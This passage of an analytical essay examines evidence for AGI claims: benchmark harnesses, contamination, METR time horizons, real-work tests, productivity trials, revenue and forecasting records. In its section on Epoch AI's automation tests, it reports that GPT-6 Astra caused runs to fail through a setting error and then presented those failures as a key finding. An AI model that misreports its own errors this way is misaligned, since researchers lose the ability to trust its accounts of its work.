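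An older result may show this effect. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, even though the semi-private games should have been easier. Familiarity with the public games is a plausible reason, though one comparison can't establish it. Their own 99% also needs qualifying, because they ran one model on all the games, reran those with a score below 80 using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better score for each game.

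In the subtitle of its post, Nvidia said that AVO had raised Claude Opus 5 from "a 30% model baseline to 100%". The lower number is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which lists a verified score of 30.16%. ARC Prize verifies scores on the semi-private games, so Nvidia was comparing scores from two different sets of games. The two runs also used different harnesses and reasoning settings. Later in the post, Nvidia warned readers not to treat the gap as a measure of AVO's contribution. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same games at the same reasoning setting, with and without AVO.

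### How much the harness can change

A better-controlled comparison came two weeks later with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the semi-private games with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At the same "high" reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter, above its best Standard score of 62.7%.

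OpenAI had raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% had puzzled the company because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. The Decoder explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it used one standard approach to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes results for both harnesses.

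The adapter score is better for judging what a customer can do with the product, since customers can keep the model's reasoning too, while the Standard score is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize also argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, because it provides all the information needed.

The choice even determines which model is ahead. The table draws on ARC Prize's *Results*, its model pages, and Standard scores that Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* from the foundation's 4 December announcement.

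| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and noted that the site's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

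The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same amount would have paid for roughly 1,470 human attempts. A higher reasoning setting didn't always cost more. Astra's Standard run at "medium" cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, while its run at "max" cost $26,098.

The human baseline also needs careful interpretation. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and says that humans can solve 100% of the games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this means at least two people beat each game. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only six of twelve solved another, so a typical person would score less than 100%. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who finished it, which leaves out those who gave up. With the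 adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, so it is better at these games than most people.

Nvidia's result supports the claim that AVO with Claude Opus 5 can finish the 25 public games as efficiently as people do. It doesn't support the post's title claim of "100% on ARC-AGI-3", because Nvidia reported no run on hidden games. Within two weeks, though, it was out of date to conclude from Chollet's objection that AI was still far from mastering the hidden games.

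With the adapter, scores on ARC-AGI-3 are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and that it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

### Contaminated and faulty questions in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 programming problems from public software projects, so the correct fixes have been on the web for years. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by paying programmers to remove bad problems from a larger set. In February 2026, the company announced that the benchmark had lost its value and that it would stop reporting scores on it.

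OpenAI audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that 59.4% of them had tests that could reject a correct solution. In one problem, from a tool called Pylint, the tests required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If a model could pass those only by luck or memorization, the highest score it could earn without either would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the 19-point gap between that and a perfect score may have come from mistakes in the test rather than from shortcomings in AI.

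The company also found that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problems. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't name, and GPT-5.2 identified it in its reasoning by recalling Django's release notes. Remembering the answer is practically the only way to pass a problem like that, so a new model that scores a few points higher may just remember more of the web.

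Small differences between models' scores can also be due to chance. If a model passes 80% of 500 problems, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500}$, or 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 3.5 points either way. A one-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that the leading model would do better on another 500 problems of the same kind.

A worn-out benchmark no longer provides evidence of further progress, so people have to look for that evidence elsewhere. This doesn't mean that the models can't program.

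Keeping questions secret helps, but leaks can be hard to spot. ARC Prize reports top scores only on its semi-private and private tasks to reduce the risk of contamination, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the 2025 contest. Tasks in those earlier ARC tests are grids of digits that stand for colours. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the right colour names in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't supplied them, so it had probably seen many public ARC tasks in training. That is less serious than knowing the answers, but the test was supposed to be unfamiliar.

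### FrontierMath's rise from 2% to 94%

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished math problems whose answers a computer can check, in November 2024. The best models at the time solved under 2% of them. The top score rose to about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

FrontierMath's questions were private, but people still argued about who had access to them. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its o3 model had scored about 25%. People then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set Epoch AI held back. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The public model differed from the announced one, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch AI had updated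 the problem set, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But anyone who used the 25% to judge the product they could buy would have been badly misled.

The later scores are easier to believe, partly because AI has since done new mathematics outside any benchmark, where models had no answer key to memorise.

A score of 94% on FrontierMath, though, leaves little room to tell which leading model is best at mathematics. Some of the remaining 6% may be faulty questions, as with SWE-bench Verified. The top score was only 2% in late 2024 and reached 94% in less than two years, so a low score doesn't prove that a goal is distant.

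### Why percentage points mislead

A rise from 2% to 4% sounds trivial and a rise from 10% to 12% sounds the same size. Yet the first model has doubled the number of problems it can solve, and the second has added only a fifth. Statisticians often compare such changes using log-odds. For a success rate $p$, this is

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The fraction is the odds of success, so a 20% chance of success gives odds of 1 to 4. Because of the logarithm, multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount to the result.

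| Change in score | Percentage points | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |

On this scale, a step from 2% to 4% is nearly as big as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as big as one from 10% to 12%.

Percentage scores can exaggerate how much progress has sped up, as they do on FrontierMath. Its top score rose by 38 points from November 2024 to December 2025, or about 2.9 a month, and by 54 points over the next nine months, or 6 a month. That is about double the speed. In log-odds, the score rose by 3.5 in the first period and 3.2 in the second, or 0.27 and 0.35 a month, which is only about 30% faster. Most of the apparent acceleration comes from the middle of the percentage scale, where many problems are within reach at once and a small improvement in ability raises the score a lot.

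Log-odds can also mislead at the ends of the scale. A score of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and a model at 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3 would be infinite, even though their scores are only 2.3 percentage points apart. A few faulty questions can also distort differences near the top. Log-odds don't make two benchmarks comparable either, because the same improvement in a model will produce a bigger step on a test whose questions are all about equally hard than on one whose questions vary widely in difficulty.

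### METR's time horizon

The research group METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do, rather than by a percentage score. It explained the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR collected software and research tasks that take people from a few seconds to many hours, and paid skilled people to do them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded, so one very slow person doesn't dominate the average.

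METR then has an AI system try each task several times. Success becomes less common as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the results. It can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the time horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the fraction is one half, so $h$ is the length of task that the system completes half the time.

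METR's two estimates for GPT-5, 137 minutes at 50% and about 25 minutes at 80%, imply a $k$ of roughly 0.8. With that value, the curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 27% chance on an eight-hour one. The chance of success therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the horizon. GPT-5 could do some tasks that take a person a whole day, but failed at some that take ten minutes.

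The 80% figure is so much shorter because the curve of success rate against task length is shallow. Reducing failures from one in two to one in five requires tasks less than a fifth as long. Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gives about half a minute, but that estimate is unreliable because a handful of faulty tasks could change it completely. Someone who wants to leave an AI unsupervised needs to know its horizon at a high success rate. The 50% figure is more useful for tracking progress because METR can estimate it more precisely.

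A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. Many people misread it as how long the AI can work by itself. The AI may finish such a task in ten minutes, or run all night and fail.

METR's estimate of the 50% horizon rose from about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to around 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. The later estimate had a wide range, 6 to 98 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of METR's tasks, which left too few failures to fit the curve well.

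Even the low estimate of 6 hours implies that the horizon doubled about every four and a half months that year, faster than the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025. The high estimate of 98 hours implies a doubling time of under two months. So there is good evidence that progress sped up, but poor evidence about how much. These data don't support a forecast that depends on the difference between 14 and 20 hours.

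METR also cautions that nearly all its tasks are about software, and that horizons in other fields can be much shorter or longer. The tasks are self-contained, with a clear goal and usually an automatic score. The people METR times are new to the project. In one comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the programmers who maintained the software. An AI with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be doing what an experienced employee does in an hour or so. METR had to estimate the human time for many of its longest tasks, because timing people on them is slow and expensive.

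### Combining many benchmarks into one index

Since every benchmark eventually saturates, Epoch AI combines dozens of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so averaging the raw scores would favor models tested only on the easy ones.

The index instead estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as examiners do when students sit different papers. It assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

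$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates models. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. This lets the index track progress as new benchmarks replace old, saturated ones.

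Epoch AI's capabilities index uses an arbitrary scale, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. No score represents a human or AGI, so a score of 160 can't be used to work out how much of the distance to AGI is left. The index is more useful than a single test for checking whether models are improving faster than they did the year before.

Models with the same index score can also be good at different things. In November 2025 Epoch AI analysed which benchmark scores rise and fall together. The main pattern was general ability, meaning that models that did well on one test tended to do well on others. A second pattern, which Epoch jokingly named "Claudiness", was that some models, particularly Anthropic's, were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics than their overall level suggested. The index also doesn't measure abilities that its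 component tests leave out, such as lasting memory.

### What a score can support

Researchers have begun to study whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after, a question that psychologists call construct validity. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that presented benchmarks for language models. Many of the papers did not define the ability their benchmark was meant to test, or used a definition that other researchers dispute. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

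A school arithmetic test may be described as measuring "reasoning", but a model can get a word problem right by reasoning, by recalling a similar problem or by noticing which numbers usually go together. Changing the names and numbers, or adding an irrelevant sentence, helps to tell these apart. If the score drops sharply, the model was probably relying on something other than the mathematics.

A carefully measured score on hidden questions is good evidence that a particular system, in a particular harness, can do other tasks of the same kind. It can also show that one model is better than another at those tasks, if both used the same harness and the gap is larger than chance would produce. A claim that the system can do "most economically valuable work" also needs evidence that the tasks resemble that work, which no benchmark score can provide by itself.

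A high score on fresh questions can refute a claim that AI can't do something. Astra finished hidden games that nobody had explained to it, which disproved the claim that language models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. A low score is much weaker evidence of inability, because the cause may be the harness, the settings or a faulty question. OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, which had looked like a basic failure to learn from experience, by letting the model keep its own reasoning between moves.

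## Checking a claim against real work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by how well systems do economically valuable work, so anyone who claims AI has met that definition needs evidence about paid work. Paid work is usually less tidy than a benchmark task. A client may not know what they want until they see a draft, and the files they send may contradict each other.

The table ranks the kinds of evidence by how directly they bear on what AI can do, with the strongest at the top.

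| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Whether AI made people faster or better | Small, slow and limited to one kind of work |
| Blind grading of real tasks | Whether AI's work is as good as a professional's | Someone has to turn the job into a self-contained assignment |
| Acceptance by the people who use the output | Whether the work is good enough in practice | Users may overlook errors or not need much |
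| Adoption figures | Whether people find AI worth using | Trivial and serious uses count the same |
| Revenue | Whether customers will pay for it | Depends on prices and accounting |
| Employment | Whether employers need fewer people | Depends on the whole economy |

More things besides AI's ability affect the results lower in the table. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign when people may use AI, which removes most other explanations for a difference. But the number of jobs in an industry also depends on interest rates, trade and how many people it hired last year.

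Trials usually measure how much AI *helps* people, though, while the charter's definition requires outperforming them. Blind grading, in which the judges don't know who did the work, tests for that more directly.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In early 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get the best AI agents to do his job. Epoch AI presented this as a method others could copy by picking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and checking again as models improve. The agents failed all of Ho's tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

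The group has since expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports, which cover five categories of work that its staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. People grade each result against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

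*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but still designed a cluttered graph, while a human designer made a simple one. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

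The test was repeated with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

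Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average, but it completed none of the tasks to the required standard, and a manager would have sent every one back. The average therefore doesn't mean that it can do 82% of the work, and the requirements it met may also have been the easier ones. Its output could still save time if correcting a draft is quicker than starting from nothing.

The choice of tasks also makes the result look a little worse for AI than it is. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If the group keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the result will stay at "none of the tasks" as long as any hard ones are left. A better measure of progress would be the share of the original list that staff have handed over to AI.

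These are also the standards of one research organisation whose work is unlike most people's. Still, the result counts against the claim that the best public models already outperform people at most computer-based work. If that were true, the models should have met the standard on at least some of the tasks.

### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, from architecture and game development to data analysis and video animation. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours per project. They were worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder.

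An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human judges compare it with a professional's version and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent's automation rate was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest results, which are 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 therefore succeeded on about 38 of the 240 projects, compared with six for the best agent in October 2025. The 95% range for Fable 5's score is roughly 11% to 20%, so the rise is much too large to be chance. Part of the rise may come from a better set-up, though, because the newer agents had over 30 professional programs,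 up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

Fable 5 is also several months old. The results don't include Fable 5.2 or any version of GPT-6, so 15.8% is probably too low for the best systems of December 2026.

The testers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which they had adjusted to match human decisions on earlier AI models. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score from the human judges. One project asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it, which current AI agents do poorly. Anyone who reads that an AI does professional work should therefore check whether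 another AI graded it.

### Professional tasks in GDPval and code in FrontierCode

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on work from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which involve producing work such as documents, slides and spreadsheets. Other experts compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. CoinGeek reported the first results, from September 2025, which covered 220 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 won or drew 47% of the comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had won or drawn 70.9%.

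More recent GDPval rankings often come from a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 1890 points. Like a chess rating, this score measures models relative to one another, so it doesn't show how any of them compares with a professional.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes that AI makes to software by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. This standard is stricter than passing automatic tests, because maintainers also reject working code that is hard to read or maintain. Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published when it launched the model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now includes FrontierCode 2.0 in the company's main index.

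| Test | Work | Standard | Best result cited here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI's own tasks | Every requirement for an employee | No task passed (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | At least as good as the paid freelancer's | 15.8%, Fable 5 |
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | Experts prefer it or call it a draw | 70.9%, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
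| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to software | The maintainer would accept it | 49.1%, Fable 5.2 |

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons but scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI with paid professionals, so the gap must come mainly from differences in the work they test.

Task length is one possible reason, since the freelance projects took about 25 hours on average and GDPval tasks about seven. But the Center for AI Safety found that AI agents did no worse on the index's longer projects than on its shorter ones. METR's time horizon, which relies on longer tasks being harder, therefore fits the freelance results badly. The type of work probably matters more than length. Many of the freelance projects require 3D models, video or audio, and the agent has to use specialised software and notice when something looks or sounds wrong. GDPval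 has far more writing and spreadsheet work, which suits language models.

The answer can also depend on how good the work has to be. According to Fortune (2026), MIT researchers expect most AI models to reach a "minimally sufficient" standard on 80% to 95% of text-based tasks by 2029, but don't know whether AI will ever reach excellent quality as reliably. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, Fable 5 came first but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. The Decoder notes that stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can be found only by combining several sources. A busy client can easily overlook that kind of mistake.

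None of these tests takes a representative sample of all paid work. GDPval comes closest, since it covers industries chosen by their share of the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this way of choosing a mistake. Their own test concentrates on fields where they expect frontier AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. That focus makes sense for tracking the best models, but choosing by share of the economy is better for judging a claim about "most economically valuable work".

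Even a perfect GDPval score would not show that an AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher scores to go with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An accountant also has to find out which task needs doing, get the missing receipts and persuade a colleague that the figures are wrong. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

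### How much faster developers thought they were

People who use AI every day seem well placed to judge how much it helps them. A trial by METR shows how wrong they can be. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and something like a coin toss decided for each one whether they could use AI. The researchers measured the effect as

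$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The programmers expected −24% before they started and estimated −20% afterwards. The measured result was +19%. In other words, for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, believed they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. Economists and machine-learning experts did even worse, predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38%.

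The programmers also reported the measured times themselves, but recording how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. Random assignment provided the comparison without requiring that estimate.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% range of 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their large, mature projects very well, which left AI less to add, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The trial is good evidence that programmers can misjudge their own speed, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the models of late 2026 slow them down.

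METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among ten programmers from the original trial and 4% less among the new ones. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave programmers less reason to take part.

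In a November 2026 pilot, METR asked every participant to speed up the same program for training an AI model. It randomly assigned each person to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast, needing about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could choose an easier one or leave out a hard one. But the pilot covered one task and had no group working without AI, so it measures only how much better one model is than the other on that task.

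Counting output is a poor substitute for a trial. DeepTech's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026), a Chinese report on an MIT study of 100,000 developers, gives a 17-fold rise in code but only about 30% more software. An executive who cites the first number as a productivity gain is measuring only how much code was written.

METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on a whole company, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic. Its researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic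 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Even so, the researchers had access to internal data and didn't rely only on what employees felt.

### Solutions to long-open mathematical problems

The best evidence that AI can work at the highest human level comes from mathematics. In early November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed the same month.

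In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The conjecture held that any space that can be stretched into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere without tearing can also be stretched into one smoothly. The model constructed spaces that can be stretched into the sphere without tearing, but not smoothly.

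A computer can check a proof line by line if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, as happened with the main Poincaré result. Nobody had solved these problems before, so AI can do more than repeat what people have already worked out.

But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A system can fail a thousand times and waste only computing power, because one correct proof is enough and a checker can verify it. There is no such checker for a legal strategy or a building design, and a surgeon can't keep repeating an operation until it works. Several of the results also came from models that the public can't use. The results show that AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work, but not that it can do most work.

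In a similar example, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes two solved problems in theoretical physics among the claims made for Fable 5.2, a public model. The same model failed to meet Epoch AI's standard on any of Epoch's tasks. Both results can be right, since AI abilities are so uneven.

### How OpenAI's revenue is counted

Customers are paying a great deal for AI. Fortune, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, so it is not what a company earned over the past year.

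In September, news reports had given a figure of $70 billion. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), Axios reported, citing its sources, that someone had adjusted the higher figure to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The company hadn't lost $20 billion of business. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model, and the cloud company passes $20 on to OpenAI. OpenAI could count either $100 or $20 as revenue. Both methods have their uses, but comparing one company's full sales with another's share makes the first company look bigger than it is.

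Under either method, revenue on this scale makes it hard to argue that AI is useless, but it doesn't show that AI is general. Google earned more than $250 billion from advertising in 2024, and its search engine isn't AGI. Revenue also doesn't show that AI is cheaper than the people it might replace, because a company can sell at a loss. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, though much of an AI company's spending goes on future models rather than on running current ones.

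Slow revenue growth is just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling 13-fold a year. If prices fall faster than use grows, revenue can stall even as AI does more work.

### Why adoption and employment lag behind ability

Many people now use AI at work, but far fewer depend on it. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used it at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures. Individual use is growing quickly. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use had more than doubled.

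Businesses were also slow to adopt earlier technologies that clearly worked. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David explained that owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which took until the 1920s. An observer in 1900 who judged electric motors by the productivity figures would have badly underestimated them.

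A company that wants to use AI has to connect it to its records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and change how people work together. It may also need a regulator's permission. This can take years even if the model is good enough from the start.

Slow adoption can also mean that the model isn't good enough. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic impact lags because work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to check and repair it. On this view, little changes until AI can do a task well enough, and then people hand it over quickly. Economic statistics don't show whether this or slow reorganisation is the cause, so it helps to look at organisations that have strong reasons to adopt AI and know how to use it. Epoch AI, for example, has partly automated chart-making but not research planning, which suggests that AI's ability still limits adoption there.

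Employment figures are even harder to interpret. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to data from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is a small number in the United States, where employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. Some companies may also blame AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales.

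Counts of job cuts leave out people whom companies never hired. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported. They attribute the gap to reduced hiring and name AI as a possible cause. But the estimate assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued, and higher interest rates could also have reduced hiring.

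Jobs can hold steady even when AI takes over many tasks. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, contrasts the growth of AI's abilities with the growth of people's comparative advantage, meaning the work it still makes most sense for people to do, in its discussion of the Remote Labor Index. If AI drafts a designer's first versions, the designer may spend more time with clients and take on more projects. An employer could then have as many designers as before, even though AI does half of what they used to do.

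## Scoring the people who make predictions

Someone who announces that AGI is two years away has usually made earlier predictions whose dates have passed. That record shows how often the person has been right and whether they tend to expect things too early or too late, though it can't settle the new claim. Looking up the record is more reliable than going from memory, because people remember the spectacular failures and successes and forget the rest.

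### How to collect and grade a record

1. Collect every prediction the person made in a chosen period, before checking how any of them turned out.
2. Set aside those without a date or a recognisable event, and report how many there were.
3. For the rest, write down what would count as coming true, and give words such as "probably" a number.
4. Score them, ideally without knowing who said what.
5. Work out how a simple rule would have scored on the same questions.

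The last step in scoring forecasters, which people often skip, is to compare their record with the results of following a simple rule. The usual rules are "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". Someone who says every December that next year's AI will beat this year's will nearly always be right, but deserves little credit because anyone following the second rule would predict the same.

Trend extrapolations need as much scrutiny as forecasts. In August 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete software tasks of about 25 minutes 80% of the time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that most members of a forecasting panel expected this 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. Extending METR's long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, would have given 2.2 hours, while extending the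 faster trend since 2024, in which it doubles about every four months, would have given 7.7 hours.

AI systems passed three hours in April 2026, so the faster trend gave a better forecast than the panel, although METR changed its set of tasks in the meantime. Todd, who expected six hours, says his forecasts often fell about halfway between the two trends because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster one would last. A scorer also has to choose in advance which part of a trend to use, because otherwise it's easy to find one that makes a forecaster look clever or foolish.

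### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters usually score probabilities with a formula that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

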